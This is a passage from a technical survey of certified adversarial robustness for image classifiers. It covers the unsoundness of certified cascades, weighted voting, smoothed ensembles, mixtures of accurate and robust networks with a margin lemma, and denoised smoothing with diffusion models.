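Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, built a cascade of certified networks. They had noticed that certified training restricts a network so strongly that many of its weights become zero, leaving much of its capacity unused. They therefore trained a sequence of networks, each only on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. At test time, the cascade runs the networks in the same order and returns the class and certificate of the first one that certifies the input. If none does, it returns the last network's class without a certificate.

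With residual networks on CIFAR-10 and l-infinity perturbations of size 2/255, the cascade seemed to raise certified accuracy from 53.9% to 63.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 68.3% to 64.1%, which Wong and colleagues expected, since a cascade brings the two accuracies closer together.

The counterexample of Mangal and colleagues needs only two networks, A and B, in that order, and two inputs, x and x′, within ε of each other.

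1. At x, network A has no certificate. Network B predicts "cat" and has one, so the cascade returns "cat" with a certificate.
2. At x′, network A predicts "dog" and has a certificate. The cascade returns "dog" with a certificate and never uses B.
3. Both networks are sound. A's certificate at x′ implies that A also predicts "dog" at x, and it does, although its verifier cannot certify x. B's certificate at x implies that B also predicts "cat" at x′, and it does.
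4. The cascade's prediction still changes between x and x′, so both of its certificates are false.

B's certificate guarantees what B predicts at x′, but nothing guarantees that the cascade uses B there. ACE adds that guarantee by certifying its selector.

The problem remains even with perfect verifiers. For a single-pixel input and ε = 0.1, suppose A predicts "dog" above 0.5 and "cat" otherwise, while B always predicts "cat". A is then certified up to 0.4 and above 0.6, and B is certified everywhere. At 0.59 the cascade returns B's certified "cat", and at 0.61 it returns A's certified "dog". The cascade therefore has a new decision boundary at 0.6, with certified inputs on both sides.

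In deployment, the clean image could be at 0.59 and the received one at 0.61, so a certificate at the received image would not show that the two have the same class.

Combining certificates is safe when they all describe the same classifier. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) applies several certification methods to one model. If each method's radius is valid for that model, the largest radius is valid too. This takes little extra computation, because the methods can share noisy copies.

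### An attack on published cascades

Mangal and colleagues attacked the cascades that Wong and colleagues had released. For each image x, the attack searches for a permitted perturbed image x′ that causes the cascade to use a network with a different answer. A network that certifies x′ must give x the same class, because its certificate also covers x. The attacker therefore needs either a network that already disagrees with the cascade at x, or the last network, which can answer without a certificate.

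The table shows six of the 15 cascades they tested.

| Images and perturbation size | Networks | Best single network, certified | Cascade, claimed certified | Cascade, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, l-infinity 0.1 | Small, trained on exact bounds | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| Digits, l-infinity 0.3 | Large | 58.02% | 65.50% | 9.65% |
| Digits, l2 1.58 | Large | 43.96% | 74.50% | 35.81% |
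| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 2/255 | Large | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | Small | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 36/255 | Large | 50.26% | 58.72% | 57.17% |

In the first row, the attack broke 89% of the claimed certificates on correctly classified digits. The best network alone was provably right on 95.54% of the digits. Adding the other networks raised the claimed certified accuracy by less than one point but removed nearly all the robustness.

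The damage on CIFAR-10 was much smaller. At size 2/255, the attack broke about 10% of the large cascade's claimed certificates, and the cascade's accuracy under attack, 58.15%, is still above the 52.65% certified accuracy of its best single network. This cascade might be more robust than any of its networks, but its certificates do not prove it. Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below the certified accuracy of its best network. In their results, this is true of seven of the 15 cascades, and all seven are on handwritten digits.

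The training order probably explains the difference. On digits at size 0.1, the first network certifies about 95% of the images, so the later ones train on a small, unusual remainder and may do badly on ordinary digits. An attacker only has to move an ordinary digit to a point where the first network's certificate fails, even though that network's prediction there is still correct. On CIFAR-10, the first network leaves about half of the images to the later ones, so they see more ordinary examples.

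### Repairing the cascade

A cascade can issue valid certificates if it also checks the predictions of the networks it does not use. Suppose every network predicts "cat" at x and the last one certifies that prediction. Any network that certifies a nearby x′ must also predict "cat" there, because it predicted "cat" at x. If no network certifies x′, the last network answers, and its certificate at x means it also predicts "cat" at x′. This rule would certify few images in the cascades of Wong and colleagues, whose networks have few certifiable images in common.

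*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023), the source of the Multiscale method in the earlier ImageNet comparison, corrects the cascade's certificate for randomized smoothing. It combines smoothed classifiers with different noise levels, each of which either predicts a class or abstains and passes the input to the next. It proves that the cascade keeps the certified radius of the classifier that answers if, for every perturbation within that radius, each earlier classifier either abstains or predicts the same class.

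Suppose the first classifier uses σ = 1 and returns a class only when it has more than half of the votes. At x it abstains, and the largest share for any class other than "cat" is 30%. The second classifier uses σ = 0.5 and certifies "cat" up to a radius of 1.16. Φ⁻¹ of a vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so no other class can reach half of the first classifier's votes within a distance of 0.52. The cascade's certificate is therefore valid up to 0.52, less than half of the second classifier's radius.

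*Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) uses a cascade to bound the average error under attack instead of certifying single images. Each classifier abstains where it is not robust. If it answers at x′, it gives the same answer as at the clean image x, so it can be wrong only if it misclassifies x. The error under attack therefore stays low if each classifier is accurate on the clean images left to it and few images remain at the end. To guarantee that a classifier answers everywhere within ε of x, the paper requires it to be robust over a larger set, up to 2ε for a norm threat model. Mangal and colleagues list this work among the unsound cascades, but their counterexample does not contradict a bound on the average error.

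### Weighted voting

Mangal and colleagues propose voting as a sound replacement for the cascade. Each network has a fixed weight, and the weights sum to 1. The ensemble predicts the class with the largest total weight, whether or not the votes come with certificates. It issues a certificate for its predicted class c if, for every other class j,

certified weight for c > all uncertified weight + certified weight for j.

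The proof compares the votes at x with those at a nearby x′. Networks with a certificate at x cannot change their vote, so c keeps at least its certified weight. Networks without one may vote differently, but even in the worst case, where they all switch to the same rival j, j has less weight than c.

Uncertified votes for the winner must also count against it, because they may switch. Suppose five networks have equal weight. Four predict "cat", two of them with certificates, and the fifth predicts "dog" with a certificate. A perturbation might turn both uncertified votes into "dog", which would then win by three to two, even though "cat" leads by two to one among the certified votes. The rule correctly withholds the certificate, since 2 is less than 2 + 1.

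A voting ensemble can certify more images than any of its networks can alone. Mangal and colleagues give an example in which three networks each classify 50 of 100 images correctly and with a certificate.

| Images | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | Certified | – | Certified | Certified |
| 26–50 | Certified | Certified | – | Certified |
| 51–75 | – | Certified | Certified | Certified |
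| 76–100 | – | – | – | – |

On each of the first 75 images, two certified votes outweigh the third, so the ensemble has a certified accuracy of 75%. No other distribution of the certified votes could do better, because each image needs two and the three networks supply only 150. An equal vote therefore depends on overlap between the networks' certificates. If each network certified a different third of the images, the vote would certify none of them, even though a cascade's claimed certified accuracy would be 100%.

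Mangal and colleagues found no gain from voting on real data. They first tried the networks from the cascades, whose certified inputs overlap too little. With equal weights, the vote of the large CIFAR-10 networks had a certified accuracy of 18.07% at size 2/255, compared with 52.65% for the best network alone. On digits at size 0.1, one ensemble had a certified accuracy of 0.01%. When they learned the weights from data, nearly all the weight usually went to one network, so the vote reproduced that network's results.

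They then trained three networks separately on all the training images, changing only the initialisation and the randomness of training. These networks were too similar for voting to improve certified accuracy. For small networks on CIFAR-10 at size 2/255, the best single network certified 46.43%, an equal vote 43.48% and a weighted vote 42.35%. Clean accuracy rose slightly under the equal vote, from 60.86% to 62.79%.

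Mao and colleagues' results suggest that this similarity is hard to avoid, since even networks from six different certified training methods mostly certified the same digits. Mangal and colleagues leave open whether training designed for voting could produce the right amount of overlap.

### Certifying an ensemble as one classifier

Voting uses only each network's predicted class and whether that prediction is certified, so it ignores how close an uncertified network came to certification. Suppose that over all permitted perturbations, one network's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by at least 0.5, while another's lead can fall as low as −0.2. The second network has no certificate, but the average lead is at least 0.15, so the averaged scores always favour "cat" over "dog".

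One can therefore average the networks' scores and verify the ensemble as a single large network. Any certificate from a sound verifier is then valid, because it applies to the function that makes the prediction. Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, choose the weights of the average to maximise a guaranteed lower bound on the lead. They report more robustness than with equal weights, and typically better clean accuracy.

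Randomized smoothing makes this easy, since its theorem holds for any base classifier, including an average of several networks. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, an earlier paper from the group behind ACES, explain why averaging helps. As the noise varies, so does a network's lead for the top class, and the network votes for another class whenever the lead becomes negative. Networks trained from different random seeds partly cancel each other's fluctuations. If ζ is the correlation between their fluctuations, averaging k networks multiplies the variance by

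(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k,

which approaches ζ as k grows.

For example, if there are two classes and the lead is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the top class gets 84% of the votes. At σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then 0.50, ignoring sampling error. With ten networks and ζ = 0.5, the standard deviation falls to 0.74, which raises the vote share to 91% and the radius to 0.67. Using more noisy copies of the image cannot achieve this, because it only makes the estimate of the 84% more precise. But if the mean lead is negative, averaging makes the ensemble more consistently wrong.

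On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and ordinary noise training, averaging ten networks raised clean accuracy from 65.8% to 69.0% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 42.2% to 49.8%. Networks trained with SmoothADV gained much less from averaging. Their average certified radius rose from 0.707 to 0.730, but clean accuracy and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 each fell by 0.2 points.

An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times as many passes per noisy copy as a single network, so Horváth and colleagues stop early when the first few networks agree. This resembles a cascade, but it is sound because the stopping rule is part of the base classifier, so the certificate is computed from the votes of the whole procedure. With networks trained with another method at σ = 0.25, stopping when the first two networks agreed kept 81% of the gain in average certified radius and made certification 3.25 times faster.

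Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, also average before smoothing, and they train the networks to differ. For a small perturbation, the greatest loss of average lead depends on the length of the average gradient. If two gradients have length 1 and point the same way, their average has length 1, but if they are at right angles it has length 0.71. The ensemble can then withstand a perturbation about 1.4 times as long before it loses the same lead. More exactly, suppose the weights sum to 1 and no class score's gradient changes by more than β per unit of distance. The ensemble keeps the correct class up to distance r if, for every rival class,

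length of average gradient ≤ (average lead)/r − βr.

The training method therefore penalises gradients that add up and rewards large leads. The table shows the best certified accuracy across three noise levels at each radius, for networks trained with SmoothADV.

| System | CIFAR-10, radius 0 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.5 | ImageNet, radius 0 | ImageNet, radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 68.9% | 21.9% | 54.6% | 27.0% |
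| Average of three | 71.8% | 24.2% | 55.2% | 28.2% |
| Average of three, trained to differ | 72.6% | 30.3% | 49.8% | 30.4% |

Plain averaging raises certified accuracy by a point or two, and diversity training adds more at large radii. But on ImageNet, diversity training lowers certified accuracy at radius zero by 5.4 points.

### When averaging cannot help

*Certifying Ensembles* (Petrov, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) examines how much averaging classifiers can improve robustness when each one is already robust. It derives certificates from limits on how fast the classifiers' outputs can change. If all members have the same limit, the certificate grows with the gap between the ensemble's scores for its top two classes, so averaging improves the certificate only if it widens that gap.

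When an ensemble averages its members' class probabilities, the gap between its top two classes can be larger than any member's. This can happen when the members agree on the top class but not on the second. Suppose one network gives three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0.6, 0 and 0.4. Each has a gap of 0.2, but their average, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, has a gap of 0.4. If the members agree on both classes, the ensemble's gap is the average of theirs, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

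The possible gain shrinks as the members improve. If the best member has gap r and there are K classes, the ensemble's gap is at most

r + (1 − r)/2 − (1 − r)/(2(K − 1)).

With ten classes, a gap of 0.2 can rise to at most 0.56, and a gap of 0.8 to at most 0.89. Petrov and colleagues tested real ensembles and found that the ensemble's certificate was smaller than those of its members on more than half of the inputs.

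Disagreement about the first class can be much worse, because some choice of weights then produces an exact tie, which leaves no certificate even if every member had a large one. If all members agree on the first class, the ensemble certifies at least what they all certify. But it then predicts the same class as each member, so averaging cannot correct any mistakes on those inputs.

These limits are stricter than the smoothing results suggest, partly because it matters whether the networks are combined before or after smoothing. Suppose three networks each classify 80% of noisy copies correctly, and their errors are independent. Averaging their vote shares after smoothing still gives 80%. Taking a majority vote on each noisy copy first raises the share to 89.6%, which can give a larger certified radius. If the networks fail on the same copies, both methods give 80%.

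## Averaging the outputs of an accurate and a robust network

Averaging can also combine a robust network with one that has no robustness at all. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, run both networks on every image and take a weighted average of their class probabilities. The mixed classifier's score for class i is

f_i(x) = (1 − α)·g_i(x) + α·h_i(x),

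where g_i is the accurate network's probability for the class, h_i is the robust network's, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The mix predicts the class with the highest score. It equals the accurate network at α = 0 and the robust network at α = 1. Neither network needs retraining, and there is no selector to certify.

### From locally biased smoothing to a weighted average

The design grew out of locally biased smoothing, which Anderson and Sojoudi published in 2022 for problems with two classes. There, a single score g(x) gives the class by its sign. Smoothing with noise centred on the image leaves the predictions of a linear classifier unchanged, so it cannot make that classifier more robust. Locally biased smoothing instead shifts the image towards its true class. Since the true class is unknown, a second, more robust classifier supplies a guess h(x), either +1 or −1. To first order,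 the shifted score is

g(x) + γ·h(x)·‖∇g(x)‖,

where γ is the length of the shift and ‖∇g(x)‖ is the largest change in score per unit of shift.

The guess originally came from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. On CIFAR-10 such classifiers get only about 35% of clean images right, while an adversarially trained network can get 50% of attacked images right. Bai and colleagues therefore used a robust network instead, extended the formula to many classes, and compared four ways to set the weight. A constant weight did better than any that used the gradient. The gradient describes the score only at the image itself, so an attacker can look for a nearby point where the accurate network has a small gradient but predicts the wrong class. With a constant weight the formula becomes the average above, with α = γ/(1 + γ).

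The composite classifier averages probabilities because logits, the raw class scores, have no upper limit. Suppose the robust network has weight α = 0.75 and its logit for "cat" is 4 above its logit for "dog", which contributes a lead of 3 to the average. If an attack pushes the accurate network's logit for "dog" 20 above its logit for "cat", that contributes 5 in favor of "dog", which wins. A gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the accurate network can contribute at most 0.25 against "cat", however strong the attack. Averaging probabilities also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness in experiments with several pairs of networks.

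### The margin lemma

The robust network's certificate is not enough by itself, because the accurate network may pull the average towards another class. The robust network also needs a large enough margin. Suppose α is at least 1/2 and the robust network predicts class y at x. The lemma of Bai and colleagues states that the mix predicts y on all of B(x), the set of inputs an attacker can reach, if

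h_y(x′) − h_i(x′) ≥ (1 − α)/α

for every x′ in B(x) and every other class i. The proof takes four steps.

1. At x′, the mix's score for y exceeds its score for i by (1 − α)(g_y − g_i) + α(h_y − h_i).
2. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so g_y − g_i is at least −1, and the first term is at least −(1 − α).
3. By assumption, the second term is at least α·(1 − α)/α = 1 − α.
4. The sum is therefore at least zero, so no other class overtakes y. (The two can tie if the margin is exactly at the limit, so a strict guarantee needs slightly more.)

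| α | Margin the robust network needs |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 |

When α is below 1/2, the required margin is greater than 1 and so cannot be achieved. The accurate network then has more than half the weight and can determine the predicted class alone.

A smaller margin is not enough without some assumption about the accurate network. If the robust network's margin falls below (1 − α)/α anywhere in B(x), the accurate network might give the runner-up probability 1 at that point, and the runner-up would win. For example, if α = 0.75 and the robust network gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, an accurate network that gives "dog" probability 1 brings the weighted average to 0.45 for "cat" and 0.55 for "dog". If the robust network had given 0.7 and 0.3 instead, "cat" would have won by 0.525 to 0.475.

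Proving that the accurate network's probability gap never exceeds some G below 1 would reduce the required margin to G(1 − α)/α. In practice this would gain almost nothing, because when an attack fooled the accurate network in one reported experiment, the network's average margin for the wrong class was 0.998.

The lemma can be used with any sound method for bounding the margin, including interval bound propagation. Suppose interval bounds prove that one of ten classes leads every other by at least d in the robust network's logits. Its margin in probability is then at least (1 − e^(−d))/(1 + 9e^(−d)). At α = 0.75, certifying the mix requires d to be at least 1.79, whereas certifying the robust network alone requires only a positive d.

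### The radius for a Lipschitz network

If the robust network's probabilities cannot change quickly, a margin at x guarantees a smaller margin nearby. Let L_y and L_i be Lipschitz constants (caps on the rate of change) for the probabilities of classes y and i. At distance d the margin over class i has shrunk by at most (L_y + L_i)d. The mix therefore keeps class y up to the radius

r = [h_y(x) − h_i(x) − (1 − α)/α] / (L_y + L_i),

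taking the smallest value over all rival classes i. The norm can be l2, l-infinity or another, provided the constants use the same one.

With α = 0.75, a margin of 0.7 and both constants equal to 0.5, the mix has a radius of (0.7 − 0.333)/1 = 0.37, compared with 0.70 for the robust network alone. With the same margin and constants, the mix would reach 0.59 at α = 0.9 and would have no certificate at any α up to 1/(1 + 0.7) = 0.59. The mix's radius is never larger than the robust network's, so mixing cannot add certificates to those the robust network already has, and its benefit has to come from clean accuracy.

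### The radius for a smoothed network

The robust network can also be a smoothed one, with h the average of a base network's probabilities over Gaussian noise. The accurate network still runs only once, without noise, so mixing adds little to the computation. Write y for the top class and z for the runner-up. Bai and colleagues prove that the mix keeps class y up to the l2 radius

r = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(α·h_y) − Φ⁻¹(α·h_z + 1 − α)].

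At α = 1 the formula gives the radius of Cohen and colleagues, but for smaller α it is much too conservative. Even if the smoothed network gave its predicted class a probability close to 1, r could not exceed σΦ⁻¹(α), which is 0.67σ at α = 0.75.

The loss comes from the order of the steps in the proof. The proof first rescales the probabilities to include the required margin, and then uses the fact that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. After rescaling, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.74, and the proof treats it like any other smoothed probability of 0.74, although the original network was far more certain. Applying the same fact to the original probabilities avoids this. The mix keeps class y at distance d as long as

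Φ(Φ⁻¹(h_y) − d/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(h_z) + d/σ) ≥ (1 − α)/α,

because the left side is a lower bound on the margin at that distance, and the lemma does the rest.

The difference is large. The table uses σ = 0.5, h_y = 0.99 and h_z = 0.01, ignoring sampling error. For the Lipschitz formula, it uses the constant √(2/π)/σ, which Bai and colleagues quote for smoothed networks.

| Calculation | Robust network alone | Mix with α = 0.75 |
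|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz formula | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Published smoothing formula | 1.16 | 0.33 |
| Smoothing bound applied before the margin | 1.16 | 0.95 |

Mixing costs this image 72% of its radius by the published smoothing formula, but only 18% by the direct calculation.

### Certified results on CIFAR-10

Reducing the noise or mixing in an accurate network can raise a smoothed network's clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10. They mixed a smoothed network with a network that had 97.25% clean accuracy, and chose α so that the mix matched the clean accuracy of a second smoothed network that used less noise.

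With the Lipschitz formula, the mix certified more images at large radii and the less noisy network certified more at small ones. The smoothing formula, the better of the two published certificates, gave both systems larger radii, but with it the less noisy network certified more images than the mix.

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, repeated the comparison with a more accurate network, at 98.50%. They also replaced its probabilities with a 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the rest. This can improve clean accuracy and leaves the certificates unchanged, because the lemma already allows for the worst possible output from that network. The mix again did better than the plain smoothed network at large radii under the Lipschitz formula, but the plain smoothed network again did better under the smoothing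 formula.

Bai and colleagues suggest that smoothed networks are often right but unconfident under large perturbations, which makes them poorly suited to a method that depends on margins. That may be true, but the table shows that the published formula would produce a shortfall even with a very confident network. Nobody seems to have rerun the comparison with the direct calculation, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall would remain. The curves are also estimates, because Bai and colleagues used plain averages over 10,000 noisy copies instead of confidence bounds.

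### Why clean accuracy can still rise

When α is above 1/2, the robust network has the larger weight, but the mix can still be more accurate than the robust network on clean images. This works if the robust network's margins tend to be small where it is wrong and large where it is right.

With α = 0.6, suppose the robust network wrongly gives "dog" 0.6 and "cat" 0.3 on a clean photograph of a cat, while the accurate network gives "cat" 0.99. The mix gives "cat" about 0.58 and "dog" at most about 0.36, so it is right. On an attacked photograph of a cat, the accurate network gives "dog" 0.99, but the robust network gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.05. The mix gives "cat" at least 0.54 and "dog" about 0.43, so it is still right.

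Bai and colleagues measured these margins for two CIFAR-10 networks. They used the PGD attack, which repeatedly follows the gradient of the loss while keeping the perturbation within a permitted l-infinity size, here 8/255.

| Network and images | Accuracy | Mean margin when right | Mean margin when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clean | 95.28% | 0.982 | 0.698 |
| Accurate, attacked | 0.10% | 0.602 | 0.998 |
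| Robust, clean | 83.53% | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| Robust, attacked | 44.17% | 0.768 | 0.635 |

The robust network's margin is smaller on average when it misclassifies clean images (0.434) than when it correctly classifies attacked ones (0.768). The medians are further apart, at 0.378 and 0.933. If the weight α is chosen so that the required margin falls between the two, the accurate network can correct many of the mistakes while the mix keeps most of the robustness. In three experiments with different pairs of networks, the mix halved the robust network's error rate on clean images and kept 80% of its accuracy under attack.

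If the accurate network assigns probability 1 to one class and 0 to the rest, the mix returns that class unless the robust network's top class leads it by more than (1 − α)/α. This closely resembles hard routing by confidence, except that a proof of the margin certifies both the choice of network and the class.

### When the robust network is confidently wrong

The gain disappears if the robust network's confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, with α still at 0.6, the robust network might assign 0.95 to "dog" and 0.03 to "cat" on a clean image of a cat. Even if the accurate network is certain of "cat", the mix assigns 0.57 to "dog" and only 0.42 to "cat". Correcting this mistake would require α below about 0.52, but at that value the robust network would need a margin above 0.92 to keep a certificate.

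A larger invented example shows the effect on clean and certified accuracy. Suppose the robust network is right on 80 of 100 images and has certificates for 50 of them, while the accurate network assigns probability 1 to the right class on all 100 clean images. At α = 2/3, the required margin is 0.5, and 45 of the 50 certificates meet it.

- If the wrong class leads the right one by less than 0.5 on 16 of the 20 mistakes, the mix corrects those 16. Clean accuracy rises from 80% to 96%, and certified accuracy falls from 50% to 45%.
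- If the leads on mistakes are spread just like the guaranteed margins on certified images, only 2 of the 20 are below 0.5. Clean accuracy rises to just 82%, for the same loss of certificates. Lowering α until the mix corrects 16 mistakes would leave only 10 certificates.

Making the robust network more confident on every input, by multiplying all its logits by a large constant, would not help. Scaling the logits this way brings nearly every margin close to 1, which preserves the certificates but also keeps the accurate network from correcting the robust network's mistakes.

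There is fairly broad evidence that real networks satisfy the premise. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) checked robust networks with various architectures and training methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. After the logits were standardised, every network had a higher median margin when right than when wrong, on both clean and attacked images. But these networks were trained to withstand attacks, and their margins under attack were only measured. A certificate needs a proven lower bound on the margin, which may be much smaller than the measured value.

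### A weight that depends on the input

A fixed α is a compromise, because more weight on the accurate network would improve accuracy on clean images, while less would improve it on most attacked ones. Bai and colleagues therefore use a third network to choose α(x) for each image, which they call adaptive smoothing. This mixing network takes internal features of the other two as input. They train it on clean and attacked images while keeping the other networks' weights fixed. They prove that some function α(x) makes the mixed classifier correct whenever either network is correct, provided that perturbations cannot turn images of different classes into the same image. However, the function in the proof uses the true label to pick the network, so the theorem does not show that a mixing network can learn it.

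An attacker can also target the mixing network by looking for a single perturbation that lowers α(x) and fools the accurate network. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, the mixing network was trained on PGD attacks that had no access to its gradient, and the combined classifier kept 40.0% accuracy under that attack. When the attacks could use the gradient, accuracy fell to 30.6% under PGD and 23.5% under AutoAttack. Training on stronger attacks raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 32.9%, with 80.9% on clean images. The robust network alone had 37.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 69.2% on clean images.

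With better networks, adaptive smoothing reached 85.21% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 38.72% accuracy under AutoAttack with l-infinity perturbations of size 8/255. Neither this result nor the *MixedNUTS* results include certificates. All rows below use the same accurate and robust networks.

| CIFAR-100 system | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate network alone | 91.38% | 0.00% |
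| Robust network alone | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| *MixedNUTS* | 83.08% | 41.80% |

A certificate is still possible when the weight is learned. If α(x′) never falls below some α_min of at least 1/2, the lemma holds with α_min in place of α, because a larger weight only reduces the required margin. Bai and colleagues restricted α in this way, with lower limits of 0.84 and 0.815 for their two best CIFAR-100 systems. The robust network would then need a proven margin of 0.19 or 0.23, respectively, across the threat model. That proof is missing because the robust networks were trained adversarially and have no certificates.

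Estimating a Lipschitz constant does not give a certified radius either. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Bai and colleagues used PGD to search for the largest change in each class probability within the threat model, and the changes they found averaged about 0.125. This helps explain why mixing works so well under attack, but a radius based on this figure is not certified because the figure comes from an attack.

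### Reshaping the robust network's confidence

*MixedNUTS* keeps α fixed and transforms the robust network's logits to separate its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. It standardises the logits for each image, pushes the low ones towards zero, then raises the results to a power and rescales them. This widens the margin when one class stands out and narrows it when the top two are close. The accurate network contributes only its predicted class, with probability 1.

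Bai and colleagues chose the transformation's three parameters by trying 512 combinations. For each combination, they set α so that a fixed share of the robust network's correct answers under attack, 98.5% for CIFAR, kept the required margin. They then picked the combination that left the fewest clean mistakes above that margin. On CIFAR-100, this raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 0.9 points. On ImageNet, clean accuracy rose less, from about 79% to 81.5%, and accuracy under attack fell from 59.6% to 58.5%.

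The margin lemma also applies to the transformed network, but the transformation changes the Lipschitz constants, so the margins would need new bounds. The measured accuracies also depend on how well the attack works through the transformation, because the transformation can flatten the gradients it uses. When the attack used only the gradient through the transformation, CIFAR-100 accuracy was 42.97%. Letting the attack partly bypass the transformation lowered this to the reported 41.80%.

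### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, apply the same weighted average to two mixtures of experts. Each mixture contains several networks, called experts, and a router that weights their outputs for each image. One mixture receives ordinary training and the other robust training, and α is again at least 1/2. Zhang and colleagues derive a certified bound for the pair and use it to guide joint training of the two mixtures. They report that joint training gives higher clean accuracy and robustness than training the mixtures separately.

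On CIFAR-10, PGD aimed at the whole ordinary mixture left an accuracy of 52.5%, but PGD aimed only at its experts left 3.1%. Both attacks used the same size limit, and the full mixture classified both sets of perturbed images, so its true robust accuracy is at most 3.1%. The attack on the whole mixture was far too weak to show this. For the mixture with robust training, the whole-mixture attack was the stronger of the two and left an accuracy of 69.1%.

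Other recent designs combine components that are all robust to some degree. *CEAR* (2026) averages smoothed classifiers and compares ways to weight them. Agreement between members matters most at small radii, while weighting the stronger members more heavily helps at large radii and on harder data. Sun and colleagues also used their noise chooser to route images between two pretrained classifiers, one specialised for σ = 0.25 and one for σ = 1.0, and found that better specialists gave a better trade-off.

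## Adding a certifiable component to a pretrained classifier

A composite can also pass every input through two parts in series, instead of routing it to one network or averaging two networks. A pretrained classifier does most of the recognition, and an added component, such as a denoiser or a small trained module, makes the combination certifiable. The certificate applies to the whole chain, so these designs need neither a certified selector nor a minimum margin.

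### A denoiser in front of the classifier

Randomized smoothing needs a base classifier that copes with noise, which is why Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, leave the classifier f unchanged and put a denoiser D in front of it, a network that estimates the clean image from a noisy one. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability that f(D(x + η)) = c,

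where η is the smoothing noise, as before.

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to this system without a new proof, because the function h(z) = f(D(z)) takes an image and returns a class, which is all the theorem requires of a base classifier. The verifier counts the votes of h on noisy copies of x and computes the radius from the count as usual. The denoiser affects the certificate only through those votes, so a bad denoiser can ruin the accuracy but cannot make a certificate false. If its outputs are so poor that f classifies them erratically, no class gets a majority and the system abstains. If it turns every image into the same grey square, h always returns the same class, so the certificates are large and true but the accuracy is very low.

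The order of the steps matters. If a system denoised the image first and added the smoothing noise afterwards, the theorem would protect against small changes in the denoiser's output, but a small change in the image might cause a large change there. Stronger attacks broke many earlier defences that tried to clean adversarial perturbations out of the image. One difference in denoised smoothing is that the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added.

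Salman and colleagues trained denoisers with two objectives. One minimises the squared difference between the denoised image and the original. The other, the stability objective, trains the denoiser so that f gives the denoised image the same class as the original. Stability training left strange artefacts in the images but gave more certificates. It needs gradients from f, so for a classifier whose weights are secret, they trained the denoiser on public classifiers and hoped it would work with the secret one.

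The table shows how well this worked. Each clean accuracy belongs to the system that achieved the certified accuracy next to it.

| System | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified at 0.5 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained classifier, no denoiser | 12% | 4% | 10% | 7% |
| With denoiser, classifier's weights secret | 56% | 31% | 81% | 45% |
| With denoiser, classifier's weights known | 60% | 33% | 72% | 56% |
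| Classifier trained on noisy images | 70% | 52% | 77% | 59% |

The denoiser greatly improves a classifier that is nearly useless under noise, but on ImageNet the combination still performs far worse than a classifier trained to handle noise.

Salman and colleagues also wrapped four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without access to the underlying models. They could afford only 100 noisy copies per image. With that many copies, α = 0.001 and σ = 0.25, the certified radius can't exceed about 0.375 even if all the votes agree.

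### Diffusion models as denoisers

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to reverse a gradual noising process. Each training step mixes a clean image x with noise to get

√a·x + √(1 − a)·(standard Gaussian noise),

and teaches the model to recover x. The number a depends on a timestep and falls from nearly 1 (almost no noise) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise).

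Smoothing produces a different mixture, x + σ·(standard Gaussian noise). Multiplying it by √a gives the right amount of image, and the amount of noise is also right if √a·σ = √(1 − a), or

a = 1/(1 + σ²).

One computes a from σ, finds the timestep with that a, rescales the noisy image and runs the model at that timestep. These models use pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles all distances, so a noise level of 0.25 on the usual scale is 0.5 on the model's. This gives a = 0.8, and the model receives 0.89 times the image plus noise with standard deviation 0.45.

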